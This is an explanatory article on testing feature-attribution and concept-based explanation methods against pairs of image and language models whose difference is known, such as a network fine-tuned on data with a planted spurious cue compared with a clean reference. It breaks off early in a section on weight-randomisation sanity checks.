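# Testing explanation methods on pairs of models with known differences, such as a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version

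## What it means to test an explanation method on two models

An explanation method takes a trained model, and usually an input, and returns an account of what the model's output depends on. For an image classifier, the account is often a heatmap, with the brightest colours on the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Researchers can test such a method on a pair of models whose difference they already know. They apply the method to both models, on the same inputs, and check whether the explanations differ where the models do. In a typical pair, one model is a network trained on a large general collection of images, and the other is a copy trained further on a smaller collection that has a deliberate flaw.

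The test exists because an explanation can look sensible and still be wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee radiographs. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag that appears on the images. Suppose she draws a heatmap and it highlights the knee joint. A doctor would look there too, so she is reassured, and the hospital starts using the faulty network. But the heatmap may have highlighted the joint only because the joint has sharp edges. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, warn that highlighted object edges can look convincing to people even when they play no part in the prediction.

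### No answer key for an ordinary network

To judge whether an explanation is right, we need to know the right answer, and nobody knows it for an ordinary network. Training sets the weights, and the people who ran the training do not know which properties of an image the network responds to. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *SmoothGrad* and judge heatmaps by eye instead. They look for visual coherence (the highlights fall on the object, not the background) and discriminativity (in a picture of a monkey and a spoon, the explanation for "monkey" highlights the monkey). But coherence is a questionable criterion, because a coherent heatmap is wrong if the network relies on the background.

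Numerical tests on a single model have a similar problem. One test alters the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the score may fall simply because the network was not trained on images altered in this way. Another test measures how much of the attribution lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but the surroundings can also matter to a prediction, like the leaf under a cabbage butterfly. Sundararajan et al. found that no empirical test they could think of separated three sources of error: the altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving explanation method. They therefore proposed axioms that any good method should satisfy. Testing on two models instead relies on a known difference between them, even though the full correct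 explanation for each model remains unknown.

### The explanation methods

Most of the methods researchers test this way are feature attributions, which score each part of the input (a pixel, a word) for its importance to the output. The simplest uses the input gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network's class score S is not linear, but near a given image x it is approximately linear, with the derivatives ∂S/∂x as the weights. The method plots the absolute values of these derivatives as a heatmap, where a small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

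Raw gradients make speckled heatmaps. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with another weakness, which a one-variable network is enough to show. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which makes x look irrelevant, although the output depends on nothing else. Integrated Gradients therefore collects the gradient along the whole straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x:

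attribution to feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output from the baseline to the input. In the example, with the baseline at 0, x receives the full score of 1.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes the backward pass that normally computes a network's gradients. At every ReLU, it sets the backward signal to zero if that signal is negative or if the ReLU's input in the forward pass was negative. This keeps only the influences that increase a unit's activation, so the result is no longer a true gradient.

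Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, each of which is a coarse grid of responses to some pattern. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, the method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each map and averages it over all positions to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. LIME doesn't use gradients. It hides patches of the image in many random combinations, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results, whose weights serve as the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues recall its best-known use, which showed that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

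Concept-based explanations describe a model in terms of properties that a person can name. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user collects examples of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate the model's internal activations on those examples from its activations on random images. The concept activation vector is the direction that separates the two sets, and the TCAV score for a class is the share of that class's images for which moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the class score. With a sparse autoencoder, the user doesn't have to choose a concept in advance. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary, and ideally each entry matches one recognisable property. Influence ranking orders the training examples by their estimated effect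 on the model's prediction, or its loss, for one test input.

### A cat-and-dog classifier that can go by fur colour

Suppose that every dog in a training set has dark fur and every cat has light fur. A network can then label the photographs by the animal's shape, its fur colour or a mixture of both. Shape and fur colour are cues, which are properties of the input that a model can use to predict the label. Fur colour is a spurious cue here because it goes with the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues add that you can only tell whether a cue is spurious if you know the subject, which is easy for cats and dogs but may be hard for radiographs.

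Training data with a known bias are simple to make. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) describes a public collection of 25,000 cat and dog photographs that were sorted by hand into bright, dark and other animals. These were then recombined into one set of bright dogs and dark cats and another of dark dogs and bright cats. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) uses three networks with the same architecture, one trained for each of the same two biases and one trained on the original, unbiased data.

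Most image classifiers start from a pretrained model, a network already trained on a broad dataset. This is usually ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The pretrained model's layers already respond to edges, textures, fur and ears. Developers can then turn it into a cat-and-dog classifier in several ways.

The most conservative way to fine-tune a pretrained network is to freeze all its layers, holding their weights fixed, and train only a linear classifier on top. If z is the list of numbers that the frozen layers produce for an image, the classifier computes y = Wz + b, and training changes only W and b. *How to Probe* (2025) concludes that explanations of such a model largely reflect the frozen network. Two linear classifiers on the same frozen layers can still differ in how much they rely on fur colour if one puts heavy weights on the numbers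 in z that carry colour, but neither can use a property that z leaves out.

Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights on the new data, so every layer can change and a weak response to fur colour can become a strong one. It is also common to train only some of the layers. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) uses a ball in the picture as the spurious cue for "cat". Its classifiers started from ImageNet weights, and in one architecture the first 26 layers stayed frozen while the rest were trained at a very low learning rate. The choice of layers to train matters for the test because it limits where the two models can differ.

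### The logic of the comparison

A model's mechanism is the computation that turns its inputs into outputs, including which cues it uses. Two models can give the same answer for every image in a dataset but have different mechanisms. For example, if all the dogs are dark and all the cats are light, a network that uses shape and one that uses fur colour give the same answers. If an explanation method tracks mechanism, its outputs for two models should differ exactly where their mechanisms differ. In such a test, the altered model is the one that was deliberately changed, and the reference model is the one without that change. Comparing them has four possible outcomes.

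| | The explanations differ | The explanations agree |
|---|---|---|
| **The models differ in mechanism** | difference detected | miss |
| **The models agree in mechanism** | false alarm | correct agreement |

Results in practice are less clear-cut than those in the table. For example, an altered network may rely on the hospital tag while the reference network ignores it. If the method highlights the tag for both, it misses the difference between the models and also raises a false alarm by wrongly indicating that the reference network relies on the tag. A difference between explanations also doesn't always mean that the method has detected the difference between the models. If the heatmap of the altered network moves from the left side of the knee to the right, the explanations differ, but the shift doesn't show that the altered network relies on the tag.

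What should count as a difference also depends on what the method can express. A heatmap shows location, which doesn't separate the colour of a dog's fur from most of its shape. Penzel and Denzler object more generally that someone still has to interpret a highlighted region to identify a property. The sign of a score can matter as much as its location. If two networks are trained on opposite colour biases, dark fur is evidence for "dog" in one and for "cat" in the other, so they can classify every dark animal differently. A heatmap of absolute gradients could still highlight the same fur in both, because taking the absolute value removes the direction of the effect.

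Implementation invariance, one of the axioms proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, states the demand for agreement precisely. It requires identical attributions for two networks that are functionally equivalent, meaning that they give equal outputs for all possible inputs, however different their internal workings. This is reasonable for feature attributions, which assign credit for an output to the parts of an input. It would be too strict for a sparse autoencoder, which is used to explain the internal workings and may rightly give different accounts of two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Equal outputs on a test set are far from enough to establish functional equivalence.

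In the user studies behind *Grad-CAM* (2016), people compared explanations of two networks that made identical predictions and had to say which network was stronger. Knowing which network is stronger isn't enough to predict where in the image the explanations should differ, but a planted cue gives the researcher a specific place to look. More recently, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Position* to explain what an update did to a language model by contrasting the explanations before and after it. An auditor who does this trusts the explanation method and uses it to learn about the models, whereas a researcher testing a method starts with known models. The matched conditions that *Position* calls for apply in both cases. The inputs, the output being explained and the method's settings should be the same for the two models, or the explanations may differ for reasons unrelated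 to the models.

### Why relative importance is easier to know than absolute importance

It is hard to build a single model in which the true importance of each cue is known exactly and can be compared with the scores, because importance has no agreed unit. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the scores are open to dispute even though the whole function is known. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

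Even with that dispute unsettled, we know that x₂ matters more to a network that computes x₂ alone than to one that computes x₁ alone. Yang and Kim build their tests on comparisons like this. An experimenter cannot set how important a cue is to a network, but can make it more important to one network than to another by changing how often it appears in the training data and with which labels. Their simplest pair of networks is trained on the same photographs of scenes with an object pasted in, such as a dog in a bamboo forest. One network learns to name the object and the other to name the scene. The dog's pixels must matter more to the object network, whatever their correct score, and a test that uses no explanation method can confirm this.

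Methods can use different scales, so a score of 0.3 from one may mean the same as 0.7 from another. A useless method that scores everything 0 would also do very well on a test that only required a low score for an unimportant cue. Yang and Kim avoid both problems by comparing a method's score for the cue in one model with its score for the cue in the other.

Comparing two models misses some errors. A method that adds the same bright edges to both models' heatmaps can still show the right contrast between them, though each heatmap on its own would mislead the engineer with the knee radiographs. Similarly, exaggerating every difference tenfold doesn't change the order in which a method ranks the models.

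### The choice of partner

The frozen pretrained network is the obvious comparison for a model fine-tuned on biased data, since the experimenter can use it to study what the fine-tuning changed. However, an ImageNet network has 1,000 outputs, and none of them is simply "cat" or "dog". If the experimenter adds these outputs by training a linear classifier on the frozen features, the training images should be unbiased. Otherwise, the classifier may learn to rely on fur colour too and no longer be a clean reference. A larger problem is that fine-tuning changes more than the model's use of the planted cue. The model also learns a new task on new kinds of images, and its explanations might shift for that reason alone.

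A matched clean model removes most of this ambiguity. It starts from the same pretrained weights and goes through the same fine-tuning, but on data without the bias, so comparing it with the altered model shows what the bias changed. Ciaperoni and colleagues ask for placebo controls for a similar reason, to separate the effect of an intervention from the general drift that any further training brings. Even on the same data, two training runs from different random starts end in different weights. The difference between their explanations is the seed baseline, and a difference due to the bias should be larger than it. Penzel and Denzler study networks that tell harmless moles from melanomas. They compare a network fine-tuned on biased data, where half of the images of harmless moles contain a colourful patch, with one fine-tuned on images without patches and one that still has its ImageNet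 weights.

Comparing a trained model with a randomly weighted one is a much weaker test of an explanation method. The random network has learned no cues, so the comparison shows only whether the explanation depends at all on what the trained model has learned. A heatmap that stays the same when the weights are randomised may show little more than the edges in the image. Yang and Kim build on a 2018 study of this kind, but replace the randomised network with a second trained one so that they can say which part of the image should change in importance.

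A graded series of models can test whether an explanation reflects the size of a difference between models as well as its presence. Yang and Kim train ten scene classifiers on images with pasted dogs, making the dog less informative for each successive model. In the first model's training data, the dog appears in every bamboo forest and in no other kind of scene, so it identifies the label. It then appears in two of the ten scene classes, then three, and so on, until it appears in every image for the last model and carries no information about the scene. A method that tracks how the models work should give the dog less and less importance along the series, while a method that reacts only to the dog's presence would score it about the same in all ten.

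## How a difference between two models is created and verified

To create two models with a known difference, researchers usually change the training data of one of them. If the change introduces a bias, the network may not learn it, so researchers also have to check whether it did.

### Building the pair

Adebayo and colleagues build pairs for several tasks, including sorting radiographs of children's hands into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty. They first choose a cue, such as a text tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. Each of these occupies a known part of the image. They then tie the cue to a label with a contamination function, which takes an image, its label and the cue, and returns a changed image. For example, it pastes the tag onto every radiograph of a child before puberty and leaves the other four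 classes unchanged. They then train a network on the changed images in the ordinary way to produce the altered model. Because each cue goes with only one class, it is clear which prediction the cue should favour.

A pasted cue is easy to control but looks artificial. Researchers can instead select photographs in which the cue occurs naturally. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained one cat-and-dog classifier on photographs where people appear with the dogs but never with the cats, and another on photographs without people. The classifier that had never seen a person still reacted slightly to people, and Salman and colleagues suspect that other objects in the photographs were responsible. Natural cues tend to appear with other objects, which makes it harder to say exactly how the two networks differ.

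The cue should also be easier to learn than the property that defines the class. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) add a box of 3 × 3 pixels, whose position depends on the class, to the images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They rely on simplicity bias, the tendency of deep networks to use the simplest cue that predicts the label. When the box's position correlated strongly with the class, their networks used only the box and ignored the object.

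The experimenter also chooses how strong the correlation should be. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) varies it in Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The networks start from ImageNet weights, and the paper reports accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network handles worst. This accuracy is 91.9% when the background matches the bird in half of the training images, which makes the background uninformative. It falls to 73.8% when they match in 95% of the images, and to 38.4% when they match in all of them. The standard version of the dataset has the 95% correlation, and 240 of its 4,795 training images break the pattern. Those few exceptions evidently do a lot to keep the network relying on the bird. A perfect correlation gives the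 largest difference between the two models, but then nothing in the training data indicates that the network should learn the bird rather than the background.

The researcher chooses which layers to train and sets the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. A low rate keeps the altered network closer to the pretrained one. The matched clean model is trained with the same settings, and its data can either omit the cue or distribute it at random across the classes. Only with the second option can the network learn that the cue is uninformative.

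### A worked example with two cues

The cat-and-dog classifier can be reduced to two numbers. Let s be +1 for a dog's shape and −1 for a cat's, and let c be +1 for dark fur and −1 for light fur. A positive output means "dog". The reference network uses shape alone and the altered network mostly uses colour:

f₀ = 2s

f₁ = 0.5s + 1.5c

In the biased dataset, all dogs are dark and all cats are light, so s = c. Both networks then output 2 for every dog and −2 for every cat, so their predictions and confidence are the same. For a light dog, with s = 1 and c = −1, the reference network outputs 2, but the altered network outputs −1 and misclassifies the dog as a cat.

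Suppose we explain both networks with gradient times input, which multiplies the derivative of the output with respect to each input by the value of that input. For a dark dog, where s = c = 1, the scores for shape and colour are (2, 0) in the reference network and (0.5, 1.5) in the altered one. The explanations differ as they should, although the two outputs for this dog are identical. A useless method that only copies the magnitude of each input gives (1, 1) for both networks and misses the change. It would also give (1, 1) for both networks on a light dog, so choosing other images doesn't help.

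Raw scores can change even when a network's use of colour does not. Clean fine-tuning, on data where colour is unrelated to the label, might turn f₀ into a third network, f₃ = 3s, whose scores for the dark dog are (3, 0). The shape score has risen from 2 to 3 because the network has become more confident, but the network still doesn't use colour. The absolute changes in the scores add up to 1 between f₀ and f₃ and 3 between f₀ and f₁, so a test that only checks whether the explanation changed would detect a change in both cases. The colour score shows whether the use of colour changed, as does colour's share of the total, which is 0% in f₀ and f₃ and 75% in f₁.

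Training f₀ on the biased data would not produce f₁ if the network has the form as + bc, with weights a and b, and is trained by gradient descent on the usual logistic loss. Because s = c in every training image, the loss has the same derivative with respect to both weights, and every step adds the same amount to each. The difference a − b therefore stays at 2, whereas f₁ needs it to be −1. Training instead leads to something like f₂ = 3s + c. So a network that already uses shape well can learn some use of colour from fully biased data and still classify every light dog correctly. In a deep network, training doesn't strengthen the two cues so equally, which is why the experimenter picks a cue that is easy to learn.

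| Network | Output for a dark dog | Output for a light dog | Gradient times input for a dark dog (shape, colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ = 2s, reference | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| f₁ = 0.5s + 1.5c, altered | 2 | −1 | (0.5, 1.5) |
| f₂ = 3s + c, biased training with a weak effect | 4 | 2 | (3, 1) |
| f₃ = 3s, matched clean | 3 | 3 | (3, 0) |

### Checking inputs where cue and label come apart

The light dog reveals the difference because its colour and label disagree, and verification tests on real networks use the same kind of input. Lubana and colleagues tested each network on four versions of the data: with the box kept, with it removed, with it moved to a random position, and with it kept but the photograph replaced by a random one. When the box was moved, the network trained without boxes performed equally well, while the network trained with boxes became substantially less accurate.

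They also turn the idea into a definition. Suppose that independent factors, such as shape and background, generate each image. A network is invariant to a factor if giving that factor a random value does not increase the network's loss, and two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same factors. This definition correctly counts f₀ and f₃ as similar, because both are invariant to colour and neither is invariant to shape. But because it treats invariance as all-or-nothing, it can also count networks as similar when they use the cues differently. With the logistic loss, randomizing either cue increases the loss of f₁ and f₂ alike, so the definition counts them as similar even though they disagree about every light dog.

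Adebayo and colleagues measure how strongly a cue takes over. Their spurious score for a cue and its class j is

P(the network predicts j for x with the cue added | it does not predict j for x)

where x is an image without the cue. For the hospital tag, they take radiographs that the network doesn't assign to the pre-puberty class, add the tag, and count how many it now assigns to that class. They call a network spurious if its score is above 0.85 for one of the planted cues. A normal network has to score below 0.1 for all three cues and every class, which makes fifteen scores in the hand task. A network with an intermediate score belongs to neither group, so these thresholds pick out clear cases and leave out partial reliance.

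In the two-number example, adding the cue means changing light fur to dark. The altered network f₁ classifies all light animals as cats and all dark ones as dogs, so its spurious score is 1. The score is 0 for f₀ and f₃. It is also 0 for f₂, because a light cat's shape outweighs its fur colour after the change: the output rises from −4 to −2, which still means "cat". The score measures only changes in the predicted class, so a low score rules out a cue that overturns decisions, but not one that the network uses a little. A heatmap that shows some reliance on colour in f₂ is therefore correct, but researchers would count it as a false alarm because the thresholds would class f₂ as normal. A finer test measures how much the output changes when only the cue changes, which is 0 for f₀ and f₃, 2 for f₂ and 3 for f₁.

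Salman and colleagues use a related measure, the attack success rate. The name comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a trigger in the training data so that the network misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. The rate is the probability that a correctly classified image becomes misclassified once the trigger is added. Because any wrong class counts, the measure still works when the altered network has been adapted to a task with new labels and the class once tied to the trigger no longer exists. But a trigger can also cause a misclassification just by covering something important in the image, so Salman and colleagues compare the rate with that of a network whose training data never contained the trigger.

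Some cues are hard to add to an image convincingly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) instead uses existing photographs, subtracting a network's accuracy on those without an attribute from its accuracy on those with it. A large gap may come from a spurious cue or from a legitimate part of the class, as when a network is worse at recognising taxis that aren't yellow. Photographs with and without the attribute can also differ in other ways, so the gap is weaker evidence than the effect of an edit that changes only the cue.

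Even editing an image to remove a cue can have side effects. Kirichenko and colleagues use images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the spurious cue and a harder object in the bottom half. Blacking out the top half might seem to remove the cue, but they point out that an empty half looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. The network may therefore still use the cue when the experimenter believes it is gone. Swapping one digit for the other avoids this problem.

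### Problems with a frozen pretrained reference

A frozen pretrained network often has no output for the new task. Kirichenko and colleagues had to train a new final layer when they used their ImageNet network on ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, can serve as the reference because it can classify images for a new task without any change to its weights (zero-shot). It has one encoder for images and one for text, and training pulls the representations of an image and its own caption together. To classify a photograph, one compares its representation with those of sentences such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat" and picks the closest. But an explanation of this output concerns the match between an image and a sentence, so it may change with the wording. If the altered model has an ordinary trained classifier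 on top, the two models' explanations also concern different kinds of output.

A classifier trained on the frozen features avoids this mismatch, but the two-cue example shows that biased training images can make it rely heavily on the wrong cue. Suppose the frozen features are s and c, and the classifier starts with both weights at zero. On fully biased data the two weights grow equally, so the "clean" reference becomes a multiple of s + c. It relies on colour as much as on shape, and its output for a light dog is 0. In the ImageNet-9 experiment, the classifier trained on ordinary photographs reached 92% accuracy on objects against a black background but only 86% when objects and backgrounds were mixed at random. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the frozen network supplies features of both the object and the background. Training the classifier on the mixed images improved its performance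 on both tests.

Retraining only a network's last layer has a limited effect on which features the network relies on. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this with images whose shape suggests one class and whose texture suggests another. A standard ImageNet network classifies 21.4% of these images by shape. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual texture raises the figure to 34%, while training a whole network on such images gives 81.4%. The bias that remains in a reference model after its last layer is retrained depends on its frozen features.

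The bias may also have been in the pretrained network all along. Salman and colleagues explain with a linear classifier why fine-tuning might leave it there. For an input x with label y and a classifier with weights w, the gradient of the logistic loss is

(σ(w·x) − y) x

where σ turns the output into a probability. Whatever the factor in brackets, the step is a multiple of x. Training can therefore change w only in directions that the new inputs span. If a cue corresponds to a direction perpendicular to all of them, the classifier responds to it exactly as strongly after fine-tuning as before. Such directions always exist when there are fewer training examples than input dimensions. The same arithmetic kept a − b at 2 in the example with two cues.

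They then planted a cue in pretraining by putting a yellow square on some of the dog images in ImageNet. They pretrained a network on these data and adapted it to other datasets without the square. The square still caused misclassifications on the new tasks, but the effect was smaller when they fine-tuned all layers than when they fine-tuned only the last one. Putting the square on more of the ImageNet dogs made the pretrained network more sensitive to it, but the sensitivity that remained after fine-tuning showed no such trend. Scattering squares at random over the new training images removed the bias when all layers were fine-tuned, but not when only the last one was.

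A pretrained reference model may already rely on a cue that nobody planted. ImageNet has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences, and CIFAR-10 has neither. When Salman and colleagues laid a yellow circle or a chain pattern over CIFAR-10 images, the predictions of networks fine-tuned from ImageNet shifted, while those of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not. The same problem arises with text, because the language model BERT brings gender associations from its pretraining. A reference model may also have only some of the biases being tested. Yang and colleagues found that CLIP used the presence of a baby to recognise a baby's dummy, but they did not find that it linked gender to hair colour, as other networks do after training on a collection of celebrity portraits.

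In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) confirm that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but find that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it, often with a negligible effect on performance. This fits the result with scattered squares when all layers were trainable. The same pretrained bias may therefore survive one fine-tuning run but not another, which makes it harder to predict how the two models in a pair will differ.

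Computing the spurious score for both the reference and the altered model shows whether they share the cue. If both score high, they do, and an explanation method's highlighting it in both is not an error. Comparison with a network trained from scratch, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, helps show whether the cue came from pretraining or from the new data.

### New mechanisms or new weights on old ones

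Fine-tuning could give a network a new computation, or it could change how much the network uses one it already had. These are different changes inside the network, but they can produce the same spurious score. Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence for re-weighting. Their network trained on fully biased Waterbirds was 38.4% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, against 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The first network had learned to recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds overrode that information in its predictions.

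This suggested that a model could be repaired with little compute by discarding its last layer and training a new one on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. In the main comparison, this raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9% without changing the features. When handwritten digits were the cue and the correlation was perfect, a new classifier could recover the harder property if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but did less well if it was the difference between a car and a truck. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the repair on medical data. They accept that it can improve accuracy on the worst groups, but find that the repaired model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

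In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for the change inside small language models whose pretraining they controlled. The model first learned to count letters in artificial strings. Fine-tuning then taught it to count only the b's. They planted a cue in a chosen share of the strings (0%, 50%, 80% or 100%) by including exactly one more b than a. In those strings, the model could get the right answer by counting the a's, which it already did well, and adding one.

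Whether the fine-tuned model relied on the cue depended on its pretraining. If it had rarely been trained to count b's, it did well only on strings where the cue held. If it had been trained to count b's, and some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern, it largely avoided the cue. So the same biased data can change one pretrained network much more than another.

Jain and colleagues then took the models that had adopted the cue and searched for neurons whose removal would bring back the old skill. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to let the model count a's again, and it made the model worse at the task it had just learned. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could also still recover the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a "wrapper" around the old capability. The whole difference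 between the reference and the altered model may therefore be in a handful of neurons.

Another of their tests, reverse fine-tuning, retrains the altered model on the original task and measures how quickly the old skill returns. Models trained to count b's during pretraining recovered the ability to count a's in 100 to 1,000 training steps, while the other models took about 3,000. A comparison model pretrained to count b's but not a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Since 3,000 steps is not far below 4,500, the speed of recovery in those other models is modest evidence that the old skill had survived.

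They repeated the test on models that write short children's stories, fine-tuning them to stop writing plot twists and then training them to write twists again. In one case, the share of stories with a twist rose from 44% to 81% within 30 steps of this retraining, compared with a rise from 12% to 31% for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The starting 44% shows that fine-tuning had not fully suppressed the behaviour.

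Fine-tuning does not always produce a wrapper. When the model had little earlier training on b's and was fine-tuned at the higher of the two learning rates, the probe became less accurate at predicting the number of a's, so fine-tuning had degraded the old computation. Even this higher rate was only a tenth of the average rate in pretraining.

The evidence from larger language models is mixed. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) compare base models with "thinking" models, which were trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. They build a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the two models would choose a different next word, a small sparse autoencoder classifies the thinking model's activations as some kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The researchers then induce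 that step by adding a matching vector, trained beforehand in the base model, to the base model's activations. If the hybrid solves nearly as many problems as the thinking model, the base model must already have been capable of the steps.

The hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and thinking models when the thinking models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers. It closed about 11% when they were trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. The difference also appears between models of the same size. Two thinking models with 32 billion parameters each scored about 97% on a set of school mathematics problems, and their base models scored about 69%. The hybrid scored 95.5% for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 78.4% for the one trained by imitation.

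Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation installs new ones. Replacing their vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model, so the content of the vectors matters. The conclusion about reinforcement learning is better supported than the one about imitation, because low recovery may mean that the imitators have new mechanisms or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, that their way of finding vectors failed. The hybrid also uses the thinking model at every word, so it doesn't show that the base model could reason this way without it. Fine-tuning a classifier on biased labels is like imitation because both train on given answers, but a class label provides far less information than a page of worked reasoning.

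What a model can learn from fine-tuning seems to depend partly on what is easy to read from the pretrained model. In *Knowledge that is linear before fine-tuning generalizes after it*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that language models know, such as the continent of a city, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. A model might learn to answer "crab" for Paris, without being told that "crab" stands for Europe, and then be asked for the label of Munich, which it had not seen in fine-tuning. Across eleven models and 70 relations, success correlated strongly with how well a linear probe could read the original relation from the pretrained model, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model. The correlations were still between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for four other explanations, including how well the model could recall the original facts. This evidence is correlational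 and limited to facts, but it is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning attaches new outputs to existing structure.

A geometric argument by Lubana and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ are linearly connected if the loss along the straight line (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ never rises above the level expected from the losses at its two ends. They argue that two networks must differ in mechanism if they are not linearly connected even after reordering the neurons of one to match the other. Plain fine-tuning often yields a network that is connected to the pretrained one. They infer that fine-tuning on clean data can fail to remove a network's reliance on a spurious cue, and their experiments confirm this.

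The lack of a linear connection between two networks implies that they use different mechanisms, but connected networks can use different mechanisms too. In the example with two cues, every network on the line between f₀ and f₁ has weights that add up to 2, so all of them give identical outputs on the biased data. f₀ and f₁ are perfectly connected on that data, yet they give different outputs for light dogs. So a linear connection doesn't prove that fine-tuning on clean data left the mechanism unchanged, and the researcher still needs inputs where the cue doesn't match the label.

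### How deep each verification test goes

Some tests show what a model does, others show what information its activations contain, and others show which internal parts produce the output.

| Test | What the researcher does | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious score, attack success rate | adds the cue and counts changed predictions | behaviour |
| Accuracy gap | compares existing images with and without an attribute | behaviour, but other differences between the images may explain the gap |
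| Linear probe, new last layer | trains a linear classifier on the activations | representation |
| Reverse fine-tuning | measures how fast an old skill returns | internal computation, indirectly |
| Removing neurons, adding vectors to activations | changes the inside of the model and observes the output | internal computation |

Testing behaviour is usually enough for feature attribution, because changing the input tests what the method is supposed to show. For a method that describes internal activations, the activations need to be checked too. For example, a copy of f₀ could compute fur colour in one of its layers and then give it a weight of zero. Its spurious score would be 0, as for f₀, but a probe would find colour. A concept-based method would be right to report that colour is present, but wrong to report that the prediction depends on it. The behavioural test can refute the second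 claim but can't check the first.

Verifying a difference by examining the models' internals can be circular. Like a probe, TCAV begins by training a linear classifier on activations, so a probe used to verify a pair for a test of TCAV may share its errors. Jain and colleagues also compare attention maps, which show the parts of the input a language model draws on at each step, but these maps are themselves a kind of explanation. They note that each of their tools has known pitfalls, so they use several together. Removing neurons is less prone to circularity because the result is a change in the model's output. However, the search selects the neurons whose removal most helps the old task, so it can show that a small change is enough to restore the old behaviour, but not that fine-tuning changed nothing else.

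## Image classifiers trained to use different cues

The most extreme pair of image classifiers is a trained network and a copy with random weights. There is little need to test whether the two differ, because the random copy can only guess. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps (also called saliency maps) for such pairs and found that some popular explanation methods gave nearly the same heatmap for both networks. Other researchers have since replaced the random copy with a second trained network that uses a different cue.

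### Trained weights against random weights

Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and replaced the weights of its last layer with random numbers. They computed the heatmap again, randomised the next block of layers as well, and continued in 17 steps until no trained weights remained. They also randomised single layers, leaving the others unchanged, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

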